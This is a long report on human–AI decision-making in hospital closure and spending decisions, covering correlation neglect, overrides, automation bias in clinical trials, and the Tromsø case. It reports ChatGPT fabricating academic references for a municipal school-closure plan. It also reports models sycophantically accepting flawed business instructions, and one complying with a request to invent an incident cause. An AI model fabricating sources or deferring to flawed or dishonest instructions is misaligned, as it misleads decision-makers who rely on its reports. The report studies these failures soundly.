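| 0.5 | 0.14 | 19.7 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 18.0 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

The lead's weight reaches zero when the correlation equals σ_A ÷ σ_H, which is two thirds here. At higher correlations the weight is negative, so the lead's estimate of 30 minutes moves the best estimate below the AI's 18. The arithmetic is correct, but no board would want to explain a negative weight to residents, and nobody is likely to know the correlation well enough to justify using one.

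Correlation neglect means treating two opinions as independent when they rest on the same information. At a correlation of 0.5, a board that makes this mistake is very slightly less accurate than if it had used the model alone. It is also overconfident, because it believes its standard error is 3.3 when it is really 4.0.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to explain the correlation. It assumes that the person and the AI each hold some pieces of evidence from a common pool, and that all the pieces are equally informative. In the journey example, if each piece has a standard error of 12 minutes, the lead's standard error of 6 minutes corresponds to averaging four pieces, and the travel-time model's 4 minutes to averaging nine. A correlation of 0.5 means that three of the lead's four pieces are already in the model's data. At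 two thirds, all four are, so the lead's estimate adds nothing and should get no weight.

This also suggests asking the lead what they know that the analysis lacks, rather than how long they think it will take. When three of the lead's pieces of information overlap with the analysis, one is new. If the lead can identify it, an analyst can add it to the other nine, and the standard error falls to 3.8, compared with 3.9 for the best possible weighting of the lead's overall opinion. The gain is tiny in this example, but this approach doesn't require anyone to guess a correlation.

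The framework splits the effect of AI advice into the value of the information it adds to what the person already has, minus a penalty for using it badly. For someone who neglects correlation, much depends on the overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The advice helps if the overlap is under a half, however weak the AI is. Above a half, advice from a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, because most of it repeats evidence they already have and they count that evidence twice. The ambulance lead has three of the model's nine pieces of evidence, an overlap of one third, so would gain from seeing the model's estimate.

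An example from Amin and colleagues shows how much independence can matter. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. The probability of disease is only 6.5% after one flag, but 83% after two independent flags. If the doctor and the AI always flag the same patients because they rely on the same scan, the probability stays at 6.5% after the second flag. A board could easily count the same evidence twice if a consultant's letter and an AI summary both describe a unit as unsafe on the basis of one inspection report.

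The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure overlap in any real organisation. There is some evidence, though, that professionals neglect correlation. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a working paper by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, who found that radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and did not allow for the correlation between the two. The economists concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it would usually be better to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist with AI help. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that shared assumptions can have the same effect as shared data. Managers and an AI system may both assume, for example, that women will go to the nearest remaining unit.

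### When the road closes every winter

Now suppose the ambulance lead explains that the estimate is 30 minutes because the main road over the hills closes every winter. The lead is reporting a fact that could make the model's answer wrong for part of the year, so the weights above no longer apply.

Local knowledge can improve on an AI analysis when it includes a decisive fact that the analysis lacks. This is known as a broken-leg case, after an example by the psychologist Paul Meehl. A formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema this week, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should overrule the formula rather than average the two predictions, because the formula has no data on the broken leg, and that fact alone settles whether he will go.

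An analyst can usually correct a travel-time model's inputs and rerun it, which is better than overruling its result. Suppose the road is shut for three months each winter, and the journey then takes 45 minutes instead of 18. Averaging the two times with the earlier weights gives about 26 minutes, which is wrong in both summer and winter. If the analyst corrects the road map and reruns the model, the board gets 18 minutes for nine months of the year and 45 for the other three. The new run may also show that a different hospital is nearest in January, or that the district needs another ambulance. The board should then drop the lead's original estimate of 30 minutes, because the lead based it on the road closure and averaging it in would count the closure twice.

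Likewise, if the local reviewers were right that VA's demand projections left out some patients, the remedy was to count those patients and rerun the projections, rather than collect the information as a supplement.

People don't naturally separate facts from general opinions in this way. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) asked participants in online experiments to predict demand for 20 products. They could see an algorithm's predictions and sometimes had useful information that the algorithm lacked. They tended to average the algorithm's prediction with their own, using much the same weights for every product. They therefore followed the algorithm too closely when they had valuable information and not closely enough when they didn't, which raised their error by 20% to 61%.

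Telling participants which factors the algorithm used reduced the error by 25%, even when they couldn't see how it combined them. In another experiment, the error fell by 34% when researchers got participants to stop averaging and use their own information only to adjust the algorithm's prediction. A hospital can easily do both. It can give the ambulance lead a list of the model's inputs to check whether winter closures are among them, and it can use a form to ask for missing facts instead of a rival estimate.

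Not every claim of a broken leg is genuine. The highways authority can confirm how often the road has closed. The analyst should also check whether the model was trained on real winter journeys, in which case its average may already include the detours. Opponents of a hospital closure will look hard for roads that shut and may not mention the new bypass, so the corrected analysis could be biased even if each of their corrections is true. The planning team should ask for facts that would shorten the estimated journey as well as facts that would lengthen it.

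### Overrides at work

The broken-leg argument shows that an override, a human decision to depart from an AI output, can be right, but not that overrides usually are. Kesavan and Kushwaha tested this at a company that sells car parts, in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020). The company used a data-driven tool to make decisions about its products, and the experiment let its merchants override the tool.

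On the whole, the overrides significantly reduced profitability. But the merchants did better than the tool with newer products, whose sales were still growing, and worse with mature and declining ones. This is probably because a newer product has a short sales history, so the tool has less data to learn from and the merchant's knowledge is more useful. By analogy, a manager's doubts about a birth forecast may deserve more attention in a town with a large new housing estate than in one where births have fallen steadily for 20 years.

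A more favourable case comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the staff who decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave each call a risk score from 1 to 20, based on records of the family's earlier contact with public services. Staff could decline to investigate the highest-risk calls only with a supervisor's approval.

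The county later discovered that a technical fault had caused some scores to be calculated from wrong inputs. For example, a history of earlier contacts could be entered as zero. Most of the scores were still about right, but the fault let the researchers see what staff did with a wrong score when they didn't know it was wrong.

Staff often noticed a problem when the tool displayed the wrong score. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of the others. They seem to have had good reason, because more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low then received services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families. Staff also resisted some scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the calls that the tool marked as needing approval to drop, but 57% of those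 it marked by mistake. However, they were much worse at spotting exaggerated risk in calls below the highest scores.

The study was retrospective, so it can't establish why staff did so well. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that staff could still open the original records and had learned to read them before the tool existed. The researchers measured error by comparing the displayed scores with recalculated ones, but some of the differences arose because information about a family had changed after the call.

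The two studies don't really contradict each other. The merchants were competing with a tool that worked, and on most products their own judgement was worse. The hotline staff had the correct records, and some of the scores rested on wrong ones, much as the ambulance lead knows about the road. Their success doesn't show that they would have improved on a correctly calculated score. It does suggest that a hospital should let staff see the data behind a forecast. (Why people often accept wrong output even when they have such evidence is the subject of the next section.)

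### From many decisions to one closure

The merchants and the hotline staff made the same kind of decision repeatedly, whereas a board seldom votes on a closure. *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?* (Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues, 2026), a short workshop paper, examines this difference by comparing two decisions in manufacturing. One is whether the paint on a car part has a defect. The company has thousands of labelled examples, there are only two possible answers, and a mistake is usually forgivable. The other is where to build a factory, a rare decision that has many options and is hard to reverse.

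Marx and colleagues would let an AI system inspect the paintwork largely on its own. For the factory, they would use it to screen sites against written criteria and to challenge the planners, while people kept responsibility for the choice. This seems sensible, and a closure is far more like the factory than the paintwork. But the paper offers a framework with no data on outcomes, so it can't show that dividing the work this way leads to better decisions. It also treats the goal of the factory decision as clear and measurable, whereas *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) gives the allocation of healthcare resources as an example of a problem whose definition is contested. People would have to agree on what counts as a better decision before an experiment could show that combining human and AI judgement produced one.

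Feedback may also affect whether people improve on an AI analysis. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten had any condition in which participants learned the right answers as they went along. Humans and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone when participants got this feedback (g = 0.12), and worse when they did not (g = −0.17). The evidence is tentative because neither figure is clearly different from zero and no study had deliberately varied feedback.

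Berger and colleagues present this as good news because it suggests that most experiments underestimate what people could achieve with practice. But a hospital board gets so little feedback on closures that the experiments without feedback are probably the better guide for it. Explanations from the AI may not make up for the lack of feedback. Where participants saw explanations but got no feedback, people and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31).

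Some parts of a closure decision do repeat, and a hospital can test people and models on them. Ambulances, for example, make journeys every day. The hospital could pick 30 past journeys that the model was not trained on, ask the lead to estimate how long each took without looking up the answer, and run the model on the same 30. This would show how accurate the lead and the model are, and whether either always overestimates.

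The test would say less about the correlation. If the correlation across 30 journeys came out at 0.5, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.73. The best weight on the lead would then lie somewhere between 0.27 and slightly less than zero. So the hospital shouldn't take a weight of 0.14 very seriously, and would do better to use the test for finding the journeys on which the two disagree and asking why. (A later section covers procedures for pooling several people's judgements.)

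No such test exists for other parts of the decision, such as whether the midwives will move to the new site. A manager who has talked to them probably has more information about this than a model trained on closures elsewhere. But the manager's confidence is not evidence of accuracy, and some midwives may have said what they thought would save the unit.

### As forecasts improve

Better forecasts reduce the value of a general opinion. If a new model halves the standard error of the travel-time estimate from 4 minutes to 2, the best weight on the ambulance lead's estimate falls from 0.31 to 0.10, assuming independent errors. That weight reaches zero at an error correlation of one third instead of two thirds. But if the new model also omits the winter closures, its January estimates will be just as wrong as the old model's.

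Amin and colleagues go further, arguing that if people keep neglecting correlation while AI improves, the AI will eventually do better alone than with a person. In the journey example, with the overlap fixed at one third, that threshold lies between eight and nine pieces of evidence. The model already has nine, so it would do better alone.

The conclusion that the AI eventually does better alone holds only if people keep weighting its advice incorrectly. In the same framework, a person who weights the advice correctly always adds something, provided they have relevant information the AI lacks. The framework also limits the AI to evidence it can access. If only six relevant pieces of evidence are on record, the AI never reaches the point at which it does better alone. This may be the case in a remote district with few written records.

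The human contribution to forecasting is therefore likely to narrow towards unrecorded facts, and some of these will eventually be recorded. A live feed of road closures would have given the model the information that made the ambulance lead useful. A database is less likely to include a midwife's private plan to retire if the unit moves. Value judgements also remain with people, and even a perfect prediction of what residents would say about a closure does not replace asking them.

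People also have to notice when the analysis is missing a fact, which may become harder with time. The hotline staff in Allegheny County had learned to judge calls without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who started after the score was introduced would catch as many mistakes. A planner who has always worked with forecasts may know that the road closes in winter but not think to check whether the model treats it as open.

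## Why do managers and clinicians accept AI output that is wrong?

A planner may know that the hill road closes every winter and still sign off an AI forecast that treats it as open. Researchers have proposed several explanations for such mistakes, including anchoring, persuasive writing and fear of blame, but some have much better evidence than others. Most of the experiments asked doctors to diagnose written cases, and a few used business tasks, so applying their results to a board deciding on a closure takes some guesswork.

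### How much harm wrong advice does

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. Part of each gap comes from the help that correct suggestions gave, so the gaps overstate the harm from wrong ones.

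In a study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), clinicians who saw predictions from a systematically biased model were right 61.7% of the time, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* reports an 11.3% drop from the study's measured baseline, which implies a baseline of about 73%.

Unlike those two experiments, a randomised trial registered as *Trust or Verify?* used a language model. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues began it in June 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, the trial's 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o), which about 70% did. Some received error-free suggestions, while others received suggestions in which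 the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors. Physicians given the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower, despite their training and their freedom to ignore ChatGPT.

Every physician in Qazi's trial could use ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether bad advice is worse than no advice. Jabbour's results suggest it can be. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites further evidence from a simulated study of 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy below baseline.

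*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up trial with a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. In the trial, 72 AI-trained physicians received advice on six cases, with deliberate errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without these warnings (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), which suggests that the unwarned physicians could have done better. But no group received only error-free advice, so the trial doesn't show whether the newer model made physicians more or less vulnerable to wrong advice.

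Other experiments report much lower rates, partly because they count differently. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found that 28 pathology experts abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one after wrong AI advice in about 7% of their assessments. That 7% is a share of all their AI-assisted assessments, including those where the AI was right. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) recorded 736 decisions by 46 physicians on questions about skin disease. In 48 of them, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, and in 17 of those the physician gave up the right answer. That is 35% of the cases in which it could happen but only 2% of all decisions, so either percentage alone could mislead.

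There is less evidence on business tasks. In a 2023 experiment by the consultancy BCG, participants who used GPT-4 for business problem-solving performed 23% worse than those who did not, according to Fortune (2023). McGlauflin (2023) reports that the decline was larger among people who had received 30 minutes of training on ChatGPT and its limitations, because they became overconfident.

Experience in the task may protect people better than a course about the tool. In Dratsch's study, very experienced radiologists resisted bad suggestions more often than less experienced ones, and in Rosbach's, more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation of breast imaging, readers with more training were also better at resisting bad suggestions. But none of these experiments directly compared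 task experience with a course about the tool.

### Anchoring on the first figure

To measure how far a figure moves someone, researchers ask for an estimate, show the advice and ask again. The weight of advice is

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a board member thinks a journey takes 30 minutes, sees an AI forecast of 18 and settles on 24, the weight given to the AI's advice is 0.5, because the estimate moved half of the way to the forecast. Rosbach and colleagues review earlier studies, in which the average weight was about 0.3 for advice in general and 0.54 for family doctors who used an AI to assess cancer risk.

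A weight of 0.5 is best when the two estimates are independent and equally accurate, so it isn't necessarily a mistake. To show harmful anchoring, an experimenter would have to vary the figure at random, for example by showing 18 minutes to half of the members and 26 to the other half, with the same evidence otherwise. If the members' final estimates stayed close to the figure they saw, that would be anchoring.

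Rosbach and colleagues asked pathologists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, and to do it again two weeks later with the help of an AI's figures. The researchers didn't deliberately vary those figures. In a statistical model of the second estimates, the AI's figure had nearly as much influence as the pathologist's own first estimate, which the researchers took as evidence of anchoring. But the pathologists and the AI were looking at the same cells, so even pathologists who never saw the AI's figures would have given higher second estimates for images with more tumour cells, and would have seemed to follow the AI to some extent. The experiment needed a group that made both estimates unaided.

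A 2026 trial tested whether the order matters. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 American clinicians see a GPT-4 system's analysis either before or after giving their own. If anchoring did serious harm, the clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first should have done worse. They scored 85% against 82%, a difference that was not significant, and they did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. GPT-4 alone scored slightly higher than either group, so its pull was mostly in the right direction. The trial doesn't show what happens when a board sees a wrong forecast first. (A later section considers whether members should judge before they see the AI analysis.)

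### Looking for less evidence

People may also stop looking for contrary evidence once they have an answer. The usual explanation is limited attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 paper by Parasuraman and Manzey, who argued that both overreliance on automated systems and failure to check their advice come from how people divide their attention. Checking also takes effort, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. The most direct test of whether people stop looking would record which documents they open before deciding, with and without an AI recommendation.

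Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues provide some indirect evidence in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked without AI, and the rest received GPT-4's advice as a bare diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. When GPT-4's leading diagnosis was wrong, radiologists with the list gave the same answer 63% to 80% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for those with a bare diagnosis and 30% for those with the reasoning.

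Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five feels complete, so people stop thinking of anything that isn't on it. That would be worrying in an options appraisal, where a planner who asks a language model for five ways to staff a maternity unit may never look for a sixth. But the result may have other causes. GPT-4's leading diagnosis was wrong more often in the list format (35% of cases, against 20% to 25%), and radiologists might have got the extra cases wrong on their own too. The researchers counted any matching answer as following the AI, whether or not the AI had changed the radiologist's mind.

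Everett's trial also suggests that clinicians may revise their answers in response to an AI's analysis without questioning it. Of the 43 clinicians who saw the AI's analysis second, 14 asked the AI nothing beyond the required input, yet all 14 changed their answers after reading the analysis. Most changes in that group were probably for the better, since scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

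### Fluent text and convincing citations

Language models write well even when they are wrong, and readers may take good writing as a sign of good analysis. An experiment could test this by giving people the same wrong recommendation in either polished or clumsy prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the concern plausible but notes that none of the studies it identified tested it directly. NEJM Clinician says Qazi's first trial was about a "fluency trap", but that trial varied the errors, not the fluency.

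The evidence on citations is better. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians answered each question alone, then saw an answer from a system based on Meta's Llama 4, with passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. They rated whether each passage supported the system's answer and could then change their own. When their first answer was right and the system's was wrong, physicians kept their own in 23 of 25 cases if no passage seemed to support the system's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did.

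This is a large difference, but it is based on only 48 decisions. The researchers also did not assign the citations at random, so the wrong answers with seemingly supportive passages may have been more plausible to begin with. Physicians rated the passages after seeing the system's answer, and some may have rated them generously because they already believed the answer.

The passages were genuine, which makes the problem harder to catch. Anyone who looks up a fabricated source, like those in the Tromsø school report, will find that it doesn't exist. But a real study of maternity closures in another country can be found even if it doesn't support the sentence that cites it, so someone has to read the study to check.

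Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, found a similar problem in management advice. They wrote 30 business decisions, each with three ambiguities, such as a vague goal or a conflict between policies. Management experts resolved the ambiguities, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave advice on the original, partly clarified and fully clarified versions. As the tasks became clearer, the advice's average score for following their constraints rose from 3.15 to 4.53 out of 5, but its score for being practical and specific did not change significantly. A manager therefore can't tell from a concrete, confident plan whether it is based on a correct reading of the question.

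Another language model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, gave these scores. To check them, 16 practising managers rated ten of the decisions. Their average score was 4.58 out of 5, compared with Claude's 3.53, and they rated everything highly, including how well the advice followed the constraints (4.66, compared with Claude's 3.20). The writing may have impressed them, or they may just have been generous markers. They also agreed very little with each other (the average correlation was 0.16), so a single manager's approval is weak evidence that such advice is good.

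### Whether explanations help

Evidence so far is mixed on whether showing people why an AI reached its answer helps them notice when it is wrong. When Jabbour's team added visual explanations to the biased model's predictions, clinicians' accuracy was 63.9%, compared with 61.7% without them, which was not a significant improvement. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors.

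Explanations helped most in Spitzer's trial, where radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify the model's errors.

The figures only partly support this conclusion. When the AI was wrong but showed step-by-step reasoning, radiologists gave its wrong answer about 30% of the time, no less often than when it showed only a diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, against 75%), which could explain some of the gain. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for this statistically, but disappeared when they looked only at cases where every format was right or every format was wrong. They argue that this restriction removes the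 cases where the format mattered most.

An explanation is probably most useful when it contains something the reader can check. A board cannot test the claim that "demand is falling because of demographic trends", but an ambulance driver who reads that "the journey takes 18 minutes on the hill road" can object that the road closes in winter.

### Time pressure and fear of blame

The pathologists in Rosbach's study made half of their estimates under a time limit. Time pressure did not make them accept wrong advice more often, but when they did accept it, their errors were larger. The AI's figure also influenced their estimates more under time pressure. Some earlier studies found that people rely on automation more when short of time, while others found that they rely on it less. Board members face a different kind of time pressure, since they may have a weekend to read several hundred pages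 rather than a few seconds to look at an image. This probably makes them more likely to rely on the summary, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Fear of blame is one of the most plausible reasons people accept wrong AI output, but there is hardly any evidence for it. A manager who follows a wrong forecast can point to the forecast, while one who wrongly overrides a forecast has no such excuse. The trials by Qazi, Chanda, Spitzer and Everett used written cases in which no patient could come to harm, so their participants had little reason to fear blame. Researchers could test this explanation by requiring some participants to justify in writing any disagreement with the AI, requiring others to justify any agreement, and comparing how often each group accepts the AI's mistakes.

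The child welfare hotline in Allegheny County had such an asymmetry, since staff needed approval to go against the tool's highest scores but not to follow them. But everyone worked under the same rule, so the study can't show whether the rule made them accept more of the tool's mistakes. Managers can also be blamed for following an algorithm, and a chief executive who tells angry residents that one chose their hospital for closure will not escape criticism.

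### Advice that agrees with the asker

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with the user's stated view whether or not that view is right. Ozturk Birim and colleagues attribute it largely to training on human ratings, because raters prefer answers that confirm what they already believe.

In one test, four models received instructions for three business scenarios, each containing a deliberate flaw. One instruction defined "broad market adoption" of a global product as 100 users in the first month. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 based their plans on this definition without objecting, and only Claude 4.5 Sonnet challenged it. Another instruction was to move half of a firm's bottle customers to tubes while keeping bottle sales at their current level. Gemini and Claude objected, GPT-5.1 noticed the problem but tried to comply, and DeepSeek complied. The third was to invent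 the cause of an incident to meet a customer's deadline, and all except DeepSeek refused.

The test has only one scenario for each kind of flaw, so it can't rank the models reliably. Some models also resist pressure fairly well, as Park's experiments with business dilemmas showed. But most of the models in the test caught the unethical instruction and missed the unreasonable target. This is worrying for closures because few planners will ask a model to lie, but many may give it a doubtful assumption, such as that all the midwives will move to the new site.

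The researchers tested only models, so they didn't measure whether flattering advice makes people keep a bad plan. To test that, an experiment would have to give managers a flawed plan and randomly assign them an assistant that agrees or one that objects. There is some evidence, though, that people can mistake an AI's repetition of their own views for independent confirmation. In a sample of 58 cases from Everett's trial, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the AI had received them first, but in only 3% when it had not. Almost all the clinicians said that the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their diagnoses.

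If a language model echoes its user's view, it could lead to an extreme form of correlation neglect, where people treat related opinions as independent. Suppose a planner tells a model that centralising births is the only safe option and asks for a review. The model agrees, and the board paper reports that both the planning team and an AI analysis support centralisation. The board may count these as two independent opinions, although the model's agreement adds little to the planner's view.

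### Following good advice too little

People also make the opposite mistake. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. To show that people reject advice because it comes from a machine, an experiment has to present identical advice as coming from either a person or an algorithm. Several of the medical trials show only that doctors don't use good AI advice enough.

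In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, the physician was wrong and the AI was right in 171 decisions. Physicians took the AI's correct advice in 110 of these but not in the other 61. They gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one only 17 times, so on these questions they lost more correct answers by following the AI too little than by following it too much. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but it would have been about 87.5% if they had followed the AI every time.

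Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, compared with 74% for physicians using conventional resources. The researchers thought that the physicians lacked skill in prompting GPT-4, which may explain the result. People also give too little weight to advice from other people, so ignoring an AI's advice doesn't prove that someone is prejudiced against machines.

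*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real consultations, in which investigators compared the clinical notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help with the notes of doctors who did not. The investigators could not reliably tell the notes apart, which they regard as strong evidence that doctors weren't simply adopting the model's text. This is somewhat reassuring, but the notes would look equally similar if the doctors had ignored the chatbot, and the comparison doesn't show what they would have done with wrong advice.

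### Where closure boards probably stand

Applying these experiments to closure boards requires inference. People seem most likely to accept wrong output when they have little experience of the task, checking is difficult, the advice appears to be supported and the system has been right before. They are more likely to reject it when they have relevant experience, are confident in their own judgement or can see that the supporting evidence is weak.

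Most board members probably accept too much AI output on technical matters. Few of them have built a travel-time model, and they can't rerun one during a meeting. If the hospital already uses a system that predicts next week's admissions well, they may also trust its forecast of births in 2035, just as the radiologists in Dratsch's study trusted the eleventh suggestion after ten correct ones. But predicting admissions a week ahead is poor evidence that the system can predict births ten years ahead.

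Many members will be harder to persuade about the recommendation itself. A consultant who has worked in the unit for 20 years is confident in their own judgement and has a service to defend, and a local politician has to answer to voters. They may reject a sound analysis, but they would probably reject it from a firm of accountants too, so they are opposing the closure more than showing algorithm aversion. Members also can't be averse to an algorithm if they don't know it was used, which may happen when a machine-learning forecast reaches them under the heading "planning team projections".

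A board may therefore make both mistakes in one meeting. Its members could argue for two hours about whether to accept the recommendation to centralise without asking where the 18-minute figure came from.

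## What happened when AI output entered real closure and spending decisions?

The experiments on wrong AI advice mostly used invented cases, but in a few real decisions, journalists or investigators later worked out what an AI system had produced and who could have checked it. The best-documented case is from Tromsø, a municipality in northern Norway, which proposed in February 2025 to close eight schools and cited research that did not exist. The municipality paid the consultancy PwC to find out how this had happened, and PwC published its findings in *Evaluering av bruk av kunstig intelligens i Tromsø kommune* (2025). *Skolen min*, by Giske, Skog and colleagues, describes the investigation by their newspaper, iTromsø. The two accounts agree on most of the events but disagree on whether the AI output mattered.

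### Sources added after the text

In October 2021 Tromsø's council adopted principles for changing the school system, one of which favoured having fewer, larger schools. In January 2024 senior managers appointed a project group to draw up a plan, and they expected savings in the 2026 budget. According to Giske and colleagues, the municipality had to cut several hundred million kroner to avoid state supervision.

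The group published two documents on 18 February 2025. Tromsø kommune's *Strukturdokument* (2025) contains the plan. Under the plan, for example, Lunheim school would close by 2030 and its pupils would move to two other schools, while three other schools would merge into a new one. Tromsø kommune's *Kunnskapsgrunnlag* (2025) contains the group's evidence, including a chapter on research.

Months earlier, at a round of public meetings, one resident had asked which research the municipality was relying on, and another had pointed out that the capacity figure for Stakkevollan school was too high. Tromsø kommune's *Innspill fra folkemøter i september om ny barnehage- og skolestruktur* (2024) lists the comments from these meetings.

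PwC found that the project group encouraged its members to use AI to make the writing easier, and that they mainly used ChatGPT through private accounts. Someone gave ChatGPT a text on school sizes that the group already had and asked for a summary, then for sources. ChatGPT added references to the text, some of them to works that don't exist.

ChatGPT had to supply references for claims that had already been made, whereas a researcher normally reads studies first and then reports what they found. A language model produces text that is likely to follow from its instructions, so a reference it produces can have an author who works in the field, a suitable title and a real publisher even if the work does not exist. One of the fabricated sources was a 2019 analysis of centralisation and resource use in combined schools and kindergartens, the kind of study a municipality planning mergers would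 hope to find.

### The checks that failed

Tromsø adopted an AI policy on 2 September 2024. The policy required staff to always check AI text and never trust that it was correct. Three days later, a notice on the intranet linked to the policy without explaining it, and nobody trained staff to follow it. PwC could not tell whether the policy was already in force when the group asked ChatGPT for sources. But the group knew about the problem anyway. According to the notes of its 22nd meeting, members had to use AI responsibly.

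At the start of the project, the working group (the three people who led the work) listed 21 risks and scored each by multiplying its probability by its consequences, both rated from 1 to 5. Opposition from local communities scored 15. The list included the risk that people would not accept the forecasts, but not the risk that the forecasts were wrong. It didn't mention AI or poor quality control, and nobody updated it. Another document recorded that all the measures against these risks were in place, but PwC doubted this.

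The working group came closest to catching the mistake when someone commented on the draft evidence document, asking whether AI had generated the sources. iTromsø reported in an April 2025 headline that a warning about errors in the sources came two months before publication. The group told PwC that it had started checking the reference list but had not finished. It had also lost two days when managers brought the deadline forward. Looking up the list's 18 entries in a library catalogue would probably have taken an afternoon at most.

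Nobody had the job of making sure the comment got an answer. Each writer was responsible for checking their own text, and the others read as much as they saw fit. The education department had a written procedure requiring a manager to review drafts, but some members of the working group had never heard of it.

The last check was the managers' review. The education director, the municipality's chief executive and one of the two section heads for schools received the documents on Friday 14 February. The other section head had received a draft two weeks earlier because of a holiday. The group presented the proposal to the heads of schools and other units on Monday, and it went out to consultation on Tuesday. The managers complained that they had too little time, but PwC doubted that this kind of review could find errors in references at all, since managers read for the overall argument and staff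 further down the organisation had the specialist knowledge.

The work was also understaffed. The adviser on schools, who had worked on the 2021 principles, left in September 2024, others were on sick leave, and the municipality had frozen hiring. Most of the writing fell to the working group, which asked for more expertise on schools and did not get it. Somebody doubted the sources, and there is no sign that anyone looked into the doubt and dismissed it, so this looks more like unfinished work than automation bias.

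### Discovery, resignations and the chat logs

Teacher-training staff at the University of Tromsø found the fabricated sources during a routine check of the references while writing a response to the consultation. According to *Kommunedirektøren og anbudsskandalen* (Rypeng, Endresen and colleagues, 2026), an account by journalists at Nordlys, three researchers gave their findings to Nordlys and its rival iTromsø, and both newspapers published the story on 27 March 2025. iTromsø's reporters had also searched library databases and telephoned the supposed authors.

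Thomas Nordahl, a professor of education, said he never wrote the book that the municipality attributed to him. Peder Haug, another professor, did write a book on inclusion, but he said it would be better used as an argument against centralising schools. digi.no's *The scandal in Tromsø* (2025) reports that iTromsø could trace only seven of the 18 entries in the reference list. PwC lists seven of the others as fabricated, which leaves four that iTromsø couldn't find but PwC doesn't call fabricated. These may be real works with a wrong title or year.

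The municipality stopped the consultation the same day and later withdrew the proposal. The municipality's education director, Kari Henriksen, then stepped down. digi.no's *Kommunetopp må gå av etter KI-skandale i Tromsø* quotes her as saying that a leader must take responsibility for errors in their area.

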